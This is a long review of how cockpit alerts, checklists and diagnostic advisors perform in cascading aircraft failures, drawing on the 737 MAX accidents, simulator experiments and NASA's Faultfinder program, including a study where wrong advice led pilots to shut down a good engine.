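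On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The difference was about 59 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after takeoff, killing 346 people in all. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the risk of such a failure.

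As each aircraft lifted off, the false reading made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning. It also made the captain's speed and altitude readings lower than the first officer's, and alerts reported the disagreement. MCAS started pushing the nose down only after the crew had retracted the flaps, when the pilots already had several other indications to explain. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few movements.

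Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the controls and follow procedures they had memorised in training. FAA rules and guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing rated the hazard "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

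The simulator tests behind this rating left out the faulty sensor that caused the failure. Boeing instead moved the tail surface directly, at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The test pilots could feel heavier controls, see the trim wheel turn and notice the nose drop. Without the faulty sensor, however, the column did not shake and the pilots received no alerts about speed or altitude. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also left out the shaking and the alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses, and recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany such a failure.

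On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew landed safely with the same sensor fault. They countered several movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and they responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

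After the Lion Air crash, the FAA expanded the written procedure for a runaway stabiliser to describe the effects of a false angle reading and emphasise that the electric trim must stay off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that turn it off, and the recorded data suggest that they used them. But the emergency continued because the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, someone apparently turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the nose down again.

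The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. Its finding therefore concerns Boeing's assumptions and does not establish how far the alerts contributed to each crash. MCAS is also limited as evidence about advisors, because it moved the controls, whereas bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. The accidents are more useful as evidence of how hard diagnosis becomes when one bad sensor produces several problems that seem separate.

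### How often alerts fail to help

In 2010 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint US government and industry group, began reviewing 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost control of the aircraft. In all 18, alerting had failed to help the crew manage the hazard. Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (2017), checked whether this small sample was representative. He found alerting problems in 42 of the 46 events he had analysed by then.

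Some of these events involved two hazards, so there were 54 failures to classify. In 17 there was no working alert for the hazard, and in 11 the crew seemed not to notice it. Crews misunderstood the hazard in six cases, chose the wrong action in 16 and carried out the right one badly in four. In two of the three events with unreliable airspeed, the pilots knew that the speeds were wrong but did not get to the right checklist.

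Mumaw attributed none of the failures to giving an alert too low a priority. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's call for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The classification may explain the difference, since a crew overwhelmed by competing alerts could easily be counted among those that chose the wrong action.

As with checklists, accident reports leave out most successes, so these numbers do not measure how often alerts fail. Many of the alerts were also missing because the aircraft were designed before 1990. Mumaw adds an explanation that also applies to newer aircraft. ECAM and EICAS brought together the alerts for system failures, but alerts about the flight path, such as low airspeed or a stall, remained a mixture of voices, sounds, lights and vibrations because designers assumed that pilots would already be watching the flight path.

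### Fixed rules, adaptive advice and explanations

The flight director, the stall warning, MCAS and ECAM all followed fixed rules. Engineers could have read each rule in advance and found it sensible. For example, discarding an angle reading at a very low airspeed is reasonable until the aircraft is in a stall so deep that the speed reading falls too. Reviewers therefore have to check how several rules act together when an input they share is wrong. A bounded aid makes this easier because its rules don't change, but reviewers still have to think of each case to check.

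Unexplained changes in output were a problem on Air France 447, where the flight director came back with a new target, and on Qantas 32, where completed fuel procedures reappeared. An adaptive advisor could easily make this worse, because it would revise its diagnosis as data came in, and the crew might not know whether the aircraft had changed or only the advice. It could reduce the problem by showing the new evidence, marking what it had withdrawn, and waiting for the crew to accept a new recommendation before replacing the old one. These safeguards don't require AI, and the A330's autopilot already waited for a pilot to switch it back on.

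An adaptive advisor could help most when several systems share a faulty sensor. On the 737 MAX flights, one false angle-of-attack reading caused the shaking column, the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, and the nose-down movements. A program that compared the two sides and modelled how a false angle spreads could have presented these as a single fault. This would have been harder on Air France 447, where all three speed sources failed within seconds, so an advisor would have needed evidence other than agreement between them. The BEA later calculated the aircraft's Mach number from its ground speed, the wind and the temperature, and the result matched the recorded value well for the first minute. But the BEA had complete recordings and no time pressure. An advisor that did not check the sensors would have confirmed the false reading.

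Guidance can also continue after it is no longer valid. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026) reports that pilot Alex Fiorini urged crews at an October 2026 safety meeting to know when cockpit automation stops helping. The Air France pilots had little chance of knowing this, because the bars looked the same whether or not their guidance was useful. Engineers can write down and test a limit for a fixed rule, but an advisor that composes its answers has no clear limit and may give fluent advice about a situation unlike any in its tests. A statement of confidence would help only if it were accurate in those situations, which are the hardest to test.

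An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing. The BEA thought the flight-director bars gained credibility when they reappeared, because a pilot would assume that displayed bars were valid. A plausible reason might likewise make a wrong diagnosis more credible. Experiments with faulty advice can measure this risk more directly.

On Air France 447, a fixed message would have given the pilots the explanation they lacked. The computers had already detected the inconsistent speeds, and the BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning for such cases. But a message might not have been enough, because the pilots noticed the speed problem within ten seconds and still did not connect it to the procedure. They had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and reading ECAM was already distracting them from flying. A short instruction to hold a particular pitch and thrust would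 probably have helped them more than an explanation of the cause. The Qantas 32 crew had time to read a reason for the hydraulic procedure, and one line naming the fault in the yellow system could have made their check on ECAM unnecessary.

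## Simulator experiments with fixed-logic warnings and checklists

Simulator experiments can compare different aids on the same failure, which is impossible with a real accident such as Air France 447. In experiments with fixed-rule aids, pilots finished procedures faster and made fewer mistakes when the aid put the messages in order and showed the next step. There is much less evidence that these aids helped pilots better understand the failure or plan the rest of the flight.

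### Four displays for the same cascades

Singer and Dekker (2000), in *Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures*, compared four warning displays, with logic modelled on the Boeing 777, the Saab 2000, the Airbus A320 and the MD-11. Eight pilots flew 128 simulated approaches involving four different cascades. That is exactly enough for each pilot to fly every cascade once with each display, or 32 approaches per display.

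Pilots did worst with the display that showed every message, which left them to find the primary fault while flying an approach. They made no errors with two of the other displays, one that sorted the messages and added guidance, and one that reconfigured the aircraft's systems automatically and then reported their status.

The pilots had said they disliked the kind of guidance that helped them most. A manufacturer that relied on pilots' opinions might have rejected one of the better designs.

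The experiment was easier than a real cascade. All the messages appeared at once, whereas on Qantas Flight 32, new ones kept arriving and old ones came back. The pilots did not have to take any recovery action, so they had no chance to shut down the wrong pump or engine. The aid was also never wrong, so a pilot who followed it without thinking would have scored as well as one who understood the failure.

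Zero errors in 32 approaches is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent, so the result does not prove that the display is safe. The uncertainty is even larger because the same eight pilots flew all the approaches. The experiment is good evidence against an unsorted list, but weaker evidence that pilots can depend on sorted guidance.

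### Steps on a screen or on paper

An older experiment for NASA suggests that pilots can follow guidance well without understanding the failure. In *System Status Display Evaluation* (1988), Summers tested 12 pilots from the Douglas Aircraft Company. Each flew by hand in moderate turbulence, alone as if the first officer were incapacitated. During each nine-minute approach, three faults occurred in the fuel or hydraulic system.

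On half of the approaches, the pilots looked up the steps in a paper checklist. On the others, a screen showed the steps beside the system's status. When the screen showed a diagram, an arrow pointed to the component the pilot had to change. Each step disappeared once the pilot had done it. If the fault remained or the pilot made a mistake, new steps appeared to suit the system's new state.

The pilots took twice as long with paper. They had to find the checklist, read it and then locate the component. They also made more errors:

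| Outcome | Paper checklist | Steps on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Completed as written | 38% | 66% |
| Completed correctly in another way | 16% | 7% |
| Completed, with errors on the way | 30% | 22% |
| Wrong or not completed | 16% | 5% |

All 12 pilots preferred the on-screen steps, although they did not rate the workload as lower. Their preference matched their performance, unlike in Singer and Dekker's experiment, so pilots' opinions do not seem to reliably predict either better or worse performance.

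The experimenter also noticed that pilots responded to the steps without diagnosing the problem. They treated the task as a game of clearing the prompts from the screen. Summers warned that if the steps did not fix the fault, the pilot would have to take over without knowing what was wrong.

This was observed but not measured. The experiment's design makes it believable, because the pilots rarely needed to understand a fault to deal with it. A double hydraulic failure, for example, would normally force a crew to reconsider the flight plan. In the simulator it happened late in the approach, when, as one pilot put it, "you just fly the aircraft", and the pilots looked at the page showing which control surfaces still worked only because the procedure required it.

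Summers also found that most pilots read the alerts downwards and expected the newest one at the bottom of its group, but it appeared at the top, as it does on the 777. Even a simple sorting rule can therefore mislead a pilot who assumes a different one.

The faults were spaced so that one would not interfere with the next. Apart from the double hydraulic failures and a few faults that led to a second alert, the experiment tested single failures. It shows how much time a pilot can save by not searching for a page, but it shows very little about how to choose among competing procedures.

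### How Boeing's checklist handles several failures

Boeing designed the 777's electronic checklist to deal with competing procedures as well as skipped steps. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (2001), Boorman, a Boeing engineer, lists 15 ways in which crews go wrong with paper checklists. The 777's checklist prevents or reduces all of these errors except the complete omission of a normal checklist. The errors most relevant to a cascade are:

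| Error with paper | What the 777's checklist does |
|---|---|
| The crew does the wrong checklist for an alert | The alert places the correct checklist in a queue |
| The crew skips a checklist or leaves it unfinished | The queue lists it, and an amber indication appears |
| The crew follows the wrong branch | A box moves to the next step on the correct branch, and the other branch changes colour |
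| The crew forgets steps that are due later | The steps join the approach or landing checklist |
| The crew forgets new limits on the aircraft | The notes are collected, and the crew must review them to complete the approach checklist |
| Related failures call for conflicting actions | The correct steps appear in one checklist, and the checklists for the consequences stay out of the queue |

The last feature matters most in a cascade. Suppose the crew must turn a pump on under one checklist and off under another. A crew using paper has to notice the conflict and decide which instruction applies, but with the electronic checklist, engineers have already decided which failure is the cause and which steps are right for the combination.

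This works only for the few combinations that engineers have prepared for. For other combinations, the queue helps the crew remember every checklist but cannot resolve unforeseen conflicts.

Checklist contents can also differ between airlines. *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) describes the 777's system as the first electronic checklist that airlines could modify themselves. The checklist remains a bounded aid if an airline reviews its changes before use, but Burian's checklist studies found important differences between airlines' handbooks for the same aircraft.

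Boorman also estimated how many past accidents an electronic checklist would have prevented. Two Boeing employees selected 81 accidents for close analysis from those between late 1978 and 2001 that involved large Western-built jets with two-pilot cockpits. For each one, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that, given such an error, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two to get a fraction of a "save", so an accident with a 50 percent chance of a checklist error and an 80 percent chance of prevention would count as 0.4.

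The 777's checklist scored an estimated 15.2 saves, nearly twice the 8.3 for a simpler version with no link to the aircraft's alerts or switches. A proposed version that would also warn the crew about an unfinished checklist before takeoff or landing scored 19.5.

The figures are informed guesses by two analysts, an instructor who taught the checklist and an expert in its design. Boorman acknowledged that the analysts were not unbiased and that nobody had verified their estimates by experiment. The method also could not subtract accidents that an electronic checklist might cause.

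The saves also provide little evidence about cascades in particular. Both accidents that Boorman describes in detail involved normal checklists, which crews use on every flight. In Houston in 1996, a DC-9 captain skipped the item for the hydraulic pumps, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. In Detroit in 1987, an MD-80 crew skipped the taxi checklist and took off without setting the flaps. The crash killed 156 people. An aid that tracks checklist progress would probably have helped both crews, but neither had to diagnose a set of failures.

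*Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46 percent fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. It also describes a comparison in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members found information and calculated performance twice as fast with electronic media and gave about 1.3 times as many correct answers.

Aircraft with electronic checklists still carry paper ones, partly because an electrical failure can disable the screen. An electrical cascade can take away the electronic checklists just when the crew has the most checklists to do. A program that composed its advice on board would also need electrical power, and no paper copy could replace it.

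### When the second check becomes the only one

The 777's checklist senses the position of many switches. If a pilot selects the wrong switch, the checklist item does not turn green. This gives the crew a second check on their work, as long as they still check it themselves.

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) tested the effects of automating more of the checking. Twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short flights in a NASA simulator. One electronic checklist required the pilots to acknowledge each item, even if the aircraft had sensed that it was complete. Another marked completed items automatically. Both were compared with a paper checklist. Degani and Palmer reported evidence of a possible drawback to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's monitoring.

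Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied crews' decisions about shutting down an engine. They compared two electronic checklists with a paper one, and crews who did the steps from memory with crews who used a checklist. They concluded that making a procedure more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors.

This applied to both memorised steps and electronic checklists. A pilot who acts from memory recognises a situation and responds without looking for evidence that it might be a different one. The Air Transat 236 crew did this with the fuel imbalance procedure. An automatic checklist can produce the same result when the pilot reads a system's state from the checklist instead of from the system's own instruments.

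Reading the checklist is usually enough because the sensors are usually right, but the checklist and the automation may depend on the same sensor. A checklist that relied on the false generator-switch reading on Qantas 32 would have marked the item complete, and a pilot who looked only at it would have had no reason to question the reading.

Automation can also remove information that pilots get from each other. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, re-examined Degani and Palmer's experiment to see what the crews did as well as what they said. The checklist's design changed how pilots interacted with the aircraft and each other.

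In background research, Segal found 424 relevant accounts in a NASA database of incidents that crews reported voluntarily. In one, a low cabin pressure warning sounded at 35,000 feet, and the first officer began an emergency descent without speaking. The captain could tell what was happening from the warning and the first officer's movements, but wished they had discussed it. In another, a first officer changed the stabiliser setting during takeoff and the captain did not notice. The captain then misunderstood a warning horn and began to abort the takeoff when the aircraft was already going too fast to stop.

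A pilot who reaches for a switch and reads the item aloud gives the other pilot information. If software moves the switch, the designer has to provide that information another way.

### A checklist that moves the switches

*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks* (Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021), from Delft University of Technology, reports a test of a checklist that carries out many of its own steps. The pilot starts it with a button and can stop it at any time. The checklist moves switches whose positions the aircraft can sense, runs timers and calculates the landing distance. The pilot still handles steps that need agreement from both pilots, involve a guarded switch or cannot be reversed. The checklist is still bounded by its written steps, but it acts as well as advises.

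The analysis covered 12 airline pilots. Six used the automated checklist and six used a copy of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist. Each acted as the pilot who was not flying and dealt with two failures while answering radio calls. In the electrical failure, the left generator's drive shaft broke and the backup connection failed, so one of the main AC buses lost power. Twelve checklists appeared, and all the alerts arrived within about four seconds. In the hydraulic failure, a leak emptied one system, and there was only one substantial checklist.

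| Median time | Electrical, 787 checklist | Electrical, automated | Hydraulic, 787 checklist | Hydraulic, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in checklists | 729 s | 501 s | 322 s | 187 s |
| Finishing all checklists, including pauses | 833 s | 602 s | 349 s | 240 s |
| Choosing an airport | 475 s | 233 s | 329 s | 158 s |

Linskens and colleagues report the differences in the first and last rows as statistically significant, with p-values between 0.033 and 0.046. These values match one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests on the same rankings would give about 0.065 to 0.093, above the usual limit of 0.05. The pilots with the 787 checklist were also older and had flown an average of 10,150 hours, against 6,800. The software probably still saved time, because it needed only half a second to move a switch, but the size of the saving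 is uncertain.

The pilots with the automated checklist took about half as long to choose an airport but showed no sign of choosing better. After the hydraulic failure, two of the six pilots in each group diverted to an airport with only one usable runway. With the landing gear stuck down, they could not have reached another airport after a failed approach.

The checklist for the electrical failure included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. Five of the six pilots with the 787 checklist and four of the six with the automated one diverted to the nearest airport. After this failure, some airlines prohibit the only approach that was available there. None of the 12 pilots, including those whose own airline would have forbidden the approach, considered whether the aircraft was still allowed to fly it.

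A pilot could complete all 12 checklists correctly and still not know which approaches remained available, because none of the checklists stated this. Mumaw and colleagues' capability display provided this information in a similar electrical failure. Faster checklists give the pilot more time to consider such questions but do not prompt the pilot to ask them.

The pilots reported about the same workload with both checklists. Their self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly either, though the median was lower with the automated checklist in both failures. All six pilots who used the automated checklist wanted more feedback about what it had done. The researchers had kept this feedback short because they assumed pilots would know which switches had moved. They did not study complacency or automation bias, and the software never moved a switch wrongly.

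### A fuel leak behind a computer failure

In most of these experiments, the written steps suited the failure. Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory instead designed a scenario in which the most obvious failure distracted crews from a more serious one. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) describes how ten crews of working A330 pilots dealt with it.

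The simulated flight was crossing the Atlantic towards the Caribbean. One of the aircraft's two fuel computers was out of service before departure, which the rules allowed. When the second failed, the crew lost automatic fuel management. The aircraft was also leaking 1.5 kilograms of fuel a second, or about 5.4 tonnes an hour. The computer failure obscured the leak, so the crew had to work out where the fuel was going. The researchers added a harmless hydraulic fault as a further distraction.

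Once each crew had announced a plan, the researchers calculated how much fuel would remain on arrival, because the crews did not fly to a landing. The best crew would have landed with about 4.5 tonnes and six others with at least 2.5 tonnes. Two would have had about half a tonne or less, and one would have run out before landing. Each crew lost between 41 and 94 percent of the fuel that could leak.

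The researchers measured performance from a point at which every crew already had enough information to decide to divert, even without a diagnosis. Yet the crews flew 6 to 49 percent farther than the shortest possible distance to a suitable airport. Waiting for a diagnosis lost them fuel because the leak continued while they looked for one.

Mohrmann and colleagues saw what they call "checklist bias" in some crews, who assumed that the procedures would explain and resolve the failure. In many cases the steps reconfigured the fuel system, which made the failure harder to understand. Other crews made the opposite mistake and assumed that the computer was always to blame, as the Air Transat crew had done. The better crews read a checklist through before starting it, understood its limits and compared the fuel display with other sources.

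These explanations are less certain than the fuel figures. The researchers ranked the ten crews and treated differences in behaviour between one rank and the next as likely causes of the difference in fuel. They classified their observations before looking at the results, which reduced bias, but ten crews are too few to separate the effects of knowledge, teamwork and trust. Every crew also had the same aids, so the experiment cannot show whether a different aid would have helped.

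A fixed alert for missing fuel could have revealed the leak, and might also have helped the Air Transat crew. But if it ran on the fuel computers that failed, the crew would have lost it too. A program on separate equipment might have found the leak, or at least shown that the computer failure did not explain the missing fuel. It could also have warned the crew to divert before it had identified the cause.

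### A fair test for an adaptive advisor

Much of the benefit in these experiments came from simple rules, such as those that sorted the messages, pointed to the right component and kept the crew's place in the checklist. Summers halved the time with a screen built in the 1980s. A fair test would compare an AI advisor with the best bounded aid available. If researchers compare it only with paper or an unsorted list, they will credit it with gains that a fixed display can already provide.

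The experiments leave out the situations where the choice between the two kinds of aid matters most. Singer and Dekker's aid was never wrong, and the Delft software always acted correctly. None of these studies deliberately gave pilots false guidance, although a helicopter experiment did so with diagnostic advice. The Dutch scenario came closest to a failure that the procedures did not fit. The crews' results differed enormously in that scenario, but nobody tested a second aid.

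A stronger experiment would let the messages arrive over time and require the pilots to act on them. Only some cascades would have a suitable procedure, and both aids would sometimes be wrong. The researchers would also stop the simulation and ask the pilots what had failed and what the aircraft could still do. Measuring only completion times would give the best scores to the pilots who cleared the prompts fastest, even if they didn't know what was wrong.

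## Simulator experiments with aids that diagnose and recommend

Few experiments have tested an adaptive advisor on failures that it diagnoses wrongly. Researchers mostly tested diagnostic programs on reconstructed accidents with no pilot involved. In several experiments with pilots, the researchers wrote the advice themselves. Correct advice usually helped the pilots, but in one experiment a third of the pilots shut down their only good engine when the advice was wrong.

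### How Faultfinder diagnosed a failure

In the 1980s and early 1990s, NASA's Langley Research Center developed Faultfinder, a program meant to diagnose failures in flight and advise airline crews. *Display Interface Concepts for Automated Fault Diagnosis* (Palmer, 1989) describes a design that would monitor the sensors, diagnose the fault, plan a response and show the results to the crew.

The monitor compared each engine reading with the value that a simulation of a healthy engine predicted for the same conditions. It could therefore detect an abnormal temperature that was still within the normal operating range, before a conventional alert appeared. It passed on its findings as simple symptoms, such as high fuel flow.

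The diagnostic part, called Draphys, had two stages, which Abbott (1988) explains in detail in *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space*. The first stage used rules that linked known faults to their symptoms. The researchers wrote these rules after interviewing pilots and engine designers and studying real failures. When no rule matched, the second stage used a model of the aircraft's engines, fuel and hydraulics, with about 40 components and 100 connections between them.

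Suppose the large fan at the front of an engine fails, and the first symptom is an abnormal fan speed. For each part of the engine, Draphys traces which other parts a fault there would disturb, and it rules out any part whose failure could not explain the symptom. This leaves the fan and the sensor that measures its speed. Shortly afterwards, the compressor speed also becomes abnormal. A faulty fan sensor could not cause this, so only the fan remains. Draphys then lists the parts that the fault has definitely affected and those it may have affected.

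Some faults spread by physical damage. A broken fan blade can cut a hydraulic line in the wing, even though the hydraulic system does not depend on the fan. Draphys had a second model that showed which parts were close enough to damage each other, and could use it to trace low hydraulic pressure back to the engine. A burst engine caused this kind of cascade on Qantas Flight 32, but a model with 40 components would have left out most of the roughly 650 wires that the fragments damaged.

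For an unfamiliar fault, Draphys could often name the broken component but not what was wrong with it. Knowing the component can be enough to act on. The experts told the researchers that pilots would shut down an engine with an unexplained compressor failure, but might only reduce thrust if they knew that a compressor blade had merely eroded.

### What the tests of Faultfinder showed

Abbott tested Draphys on eight accidents that involved engine faults. Four of them had guided its design, and the other four were new to it. She counted a diagnosis as successful if the right answer was among the suspects, and by that standard the model succeeded in seven cases:

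| Actual fault | Suspects the model listed |
|---|---|
| Turbine blade separation | Fan, compressor, combustor, turbine |
| Fan failure (two accidents) | Fan |
| Foreign object in the engine | Fan, compressor, combustor, turbine |
| Water in the engine | Combustor, turbine (wrong) |
| Engine separation | Engine fan |
| Turbine disc separation | Combustor, turbine |
| Bearing failure | Compressor |

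This standard was generous, because in two of the seven successes the list contained all four main parts of the engine, so a crew would have learned only that the engine had a fault. In *Cases, Models, and Rules for Fault Management*, Karamouzis and Feyock (1994) reviewed the same eight accidents and scored the foreign-object case as incomplete and the bearing failure as a misdiagnosis.

The model did best on the accident in which an engine separated from the aircraft. It attributed the abnormal hydraulic readings to damage from the engine rather than to a separate hydraulic failure.

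The first-stage rules identified the fault in only two of the eight accidents. They misdiagnosed both fan failures as a broken turbine blade, because the two faults have similar symptoms and no rule covered fan failure. The model could not diagnose the engine that had taken in a large amount of water, because it had no way to treat something entering the engine as the source of a fault. An adaptive advisor can therefore diagnose faults that its written rules don't cover, but it is still limited by what its designers put in the model.

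Karamouzis and Feyock also tested Epaion, a program that looked up the most similar past accident and adapted its explanation to the new one. It identified the exact fault in three of six test cases. In a fourth, it identified the fuel system but not the faulty part. In the other two, it misdiagnosed a turbine blade failure as a fan blade failure and water in the engine as a foreign object.

Epaion produced a complete explanation, linking every symptom to a cause, for both of its wrong diagnoses. Its only incomplete explanation accompanied a correct diagnosis of ice in an engine. Six cases are very few, but they show that a program can explain every instrument reading and still be wrong. A pilot who judged the diagnoses by how coherent the explanations were would have had no warning of either error.

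When Boeing engineers ran Faultfinder's monitor on real engine data, it reported spurious symptoms, meaning abnormal readings with no fault behind them. Shontz, Records and Antonelli (1992), in *Flight Deck Engine Advisor*, greatly reduced these symptoms but could not eliminate them, and concluded that this problem had to be solved before anyone did much more work on the diagnosis. They were also short of test cases and had to drop most of the faults on the original list, because only Boeing's own engine groups could supply data from real faults along with matching data from normal running.

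Shontz, Records and Choi (1993), in *Spurious symptom reduction in fault monitoring*, wrote that earlier work suggested these false symptoms had "jeopardized" the whole concept. They tried filtering out known ones with rules, and predicting normal readings more accurately with a neural network. The two methods worked best together. Records and Choi (1994), in *Spurious Symptom Reduction in Fault Monitoring Using a Neural Network*, reported that a network trained on the normal behaviour of one specific engine drastically reduced false symptoms.

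Faultfinder's developers had planned to extend it and test it further. *Fault Diagnosis*, an undated status report by Abbott, describes a workstation program that handled single faults in the engines and hydraulics, and lists multiple faults, electrical systems and a simulation with pilots as future work. *A System Status Monitor for the National Aero-Space Plane* describes how Baumann and Bisbee, at the Air Force Institute of Technology, adapted Faultfinder for a proposed vehicle that would take off from a runway and fly into orbit. They added a function that suggested remedies and tested the result on theoretical sets of symptoms. The 1994 papers still describe prototypes. Faultfinder is useful evidence of how well a program could diagnose engine faults, but the accident tests had no crew to act on its answers.

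### How much correct advice helped

NASA had operators use automated diagnosis in its spacecraft work. On the space shuttle, one failed component could set off a string of alarms, and the crew had to pick the message closest to the cause because the checklist titles matched the messages.

Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft*, compared two systems for handling such failures during simulated launches of the Orion spacecraft. Eight trained operators took part. One system gave them electronic checklists, but they had to diagnose the fault and find the right checklist themselves. The other system diagnosed the fault and brought up the checklist. Throughout the launch, the operators also had to watch the flight display and respond when symbols on it changed colour.

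With automated diagnosis, the operators handled malfunctions faster and more accurately and reported less workload, particularly when there was more than one malfunction. They also looked at the flight display more often and missed fewer colour changes, which is an advantage in a cascade because someone still has to fly.

The diagnosis saved about 19 seconds on average. Displaying the checklist automatically saved another 20 seconds and needed very little software by comparison. About half of the time saved therefore came from linking a message to its checklist, which the Boeing 777 does with fixed logic.

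Better displays can also help without an advisor. Hayashi and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which astronauts worked through shuttle malfunctions with the existing displays and, several months later, with redesigned ones. In the busiest scenarios, the share of malfunctions that crews failed to recognise fell from 30 percent to 10 percent. Practice may explain some of this improvement, since the astronauts always used the redesigned displays second.

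Pilots may need more than a diagnosis to choose between recommendations. On many modern aircraft, dozens of functions share a pool of computing modules. If a module fails, the computers can move its functions to other modules, but these may not have room for all of them. In *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*, Montano, McDermid and Cairns gave 13 airline pilots a program that offered two ways to reconfigure the system. Each option switched off a different critical function, and one option was always wrong.

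| Information shown | Correct choices | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and diagnosis | 15 of 26 (58%) | 37 s |
| The same, with a diagram | 20 of 26 (77%) | 35 s |
| The same, with explanations, consequences and reliability | 22 of 26 (85%) | 29 s |

With only the diagnosis, the pilots did little better than chance. The fuller information seems to have helped them reject the bad option, and it did not slow them down. However, every pilot used the three versions in the same order, starting with the least information. They had already made four such decisions before they saw the fullest version, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

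### A display that named the wrong engine

*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) reports an experiment by Pritchett and S. Davis, published in 2000, that deliberately gave pilots a wrong diagnosis. Twelve US Army pilots flew a UH-60 helicopter in a full-motion simulator on an urgent mission to take medical staff to a crash site. They faced 14 failures without warning. An extra cockpit screen gave them information about each failure at one of six levels. The first three ranged from a general to a detailed diagnosis. The fourth and fifth added what the failure meant for the system or the aircraft, and the sixth gave instructions for recovery.

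No program produced this information. The higher levels required more knowledge than the technology of the time could realistically supply, so for most of the experiment the pilots had something close to an ideal advisor.

The pilots also needed little help. They responded correctly in 122 of 132 cases, which left too few errors to compare the levels. The researchers could not measure response times reliably either, so they had only the pilots' opinions to compare. More pilots found the screen helpful as the diagnosis became more detailed, up to the third level, but further information did not increase their number. At the sixth level, where the screen gave instructions, fewer pilots said it had sped up their decisions, and more said it had slowed them down, than at any other level.

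Pritchett concluded that how much information pilots need depends on their training. They needed only the name of a failure they regularly practise, but benefited from a more informative system when the failure was unfamiliar. That makes sense, because a name is useful only to someone who already knows the response. But the summary gives no separate figures for the two groups of failures, and the evidence is again what pilots said, which was a poor guide in Singer and Dekker's experiment.

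The last two failures tested whether the pilots trusted the screen too much. First, the screen correctly warned of an impending main rotor blade failure, which the helicopter's own warning system could not detect. Pilots who acted on the warning avoided an accident. Then engine 1 began to lose power, leaving engine 2 to keep the helicopter in the air. The screen reported a failed drive shaft in engine 2 and instructed the pilot to shut that engine down.

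| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disregarded the screen, did the correct procedure and flew on safely | 5 |
| Shut down the good engine without checking other instruments, and crashed | 4 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, noticed the conflict and recovered | 2 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, could not resolve the conflict and landed | 1 |

A quick look at the instruments could have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis, because engine 1 turns more slowly than engine 2 in both failures. The torque gauges, which show how hard each engine is driving the rotor, revealed the error. Engine 2's torque was high, but a broken shaft in that engine would have made it low. To catch the error, a pilot had to check the torque gauges and know what they would have shown if the diagnosis were right.

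All 12 pilots had dealt correctly with the same kind of failure in the other engine earlier in the session, but this familiarity did not protect them. Total flying experience made no obvious difference either.

Whether the first action could be undone mattered a great deal. The three pilots who started to follow the screen but did not crash had only reduced the good engine's power, which gave them time to notice that something was wrong. The four who crashed had shut it down. Under the Army's written procedure for the real failure, the pilot slowly reduces power on the engine with the higher torque and watches whether the other engine picks up the load. This first step can be undone and tests the diagnosis, whereas the screen's advice included no such test.

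The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can make trained pilots do something disastrous, but it doesn't show reliably how often that would happen. Four of the 12 pilots crashed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent. No comparison group faced this failure without the screen. The second pilot was an experimenter who carried out orders without raising doubts, whereas a real colleague might have questioned the shutdown. The researchers also chose a wrong diagnosis that looked right at first glance, and a less plausible one would probably have misled fewer pilots.

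### Planning the rest of the flight

Checklists offer little help with planning the landing, so an advisor could be more useful for that task. In a second experiment in the same report, T. L. Chen and Pritchett tested a landing-planning aid with 12 airline pilots. The pilots flew a desktop simulation of a Boeing 747-400 in cloud. In half the scenarios the aircraft was damaged, for example with a stuck rudder. In the rest it flew normally but had to land urgently because of smoke, a cargo fire or a medical emergency.

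Each pilot had 15 minutes to plan the approach and then flew it. Sometimes they had only paper charts, and sometimes they also had one of two versions of a planning program. With the basic version, the pilot entered a series of turns, descents and speed changes, and the program calculated the resulting path. The other version started with a complete plan, which the pilot could accept, change or ignore.

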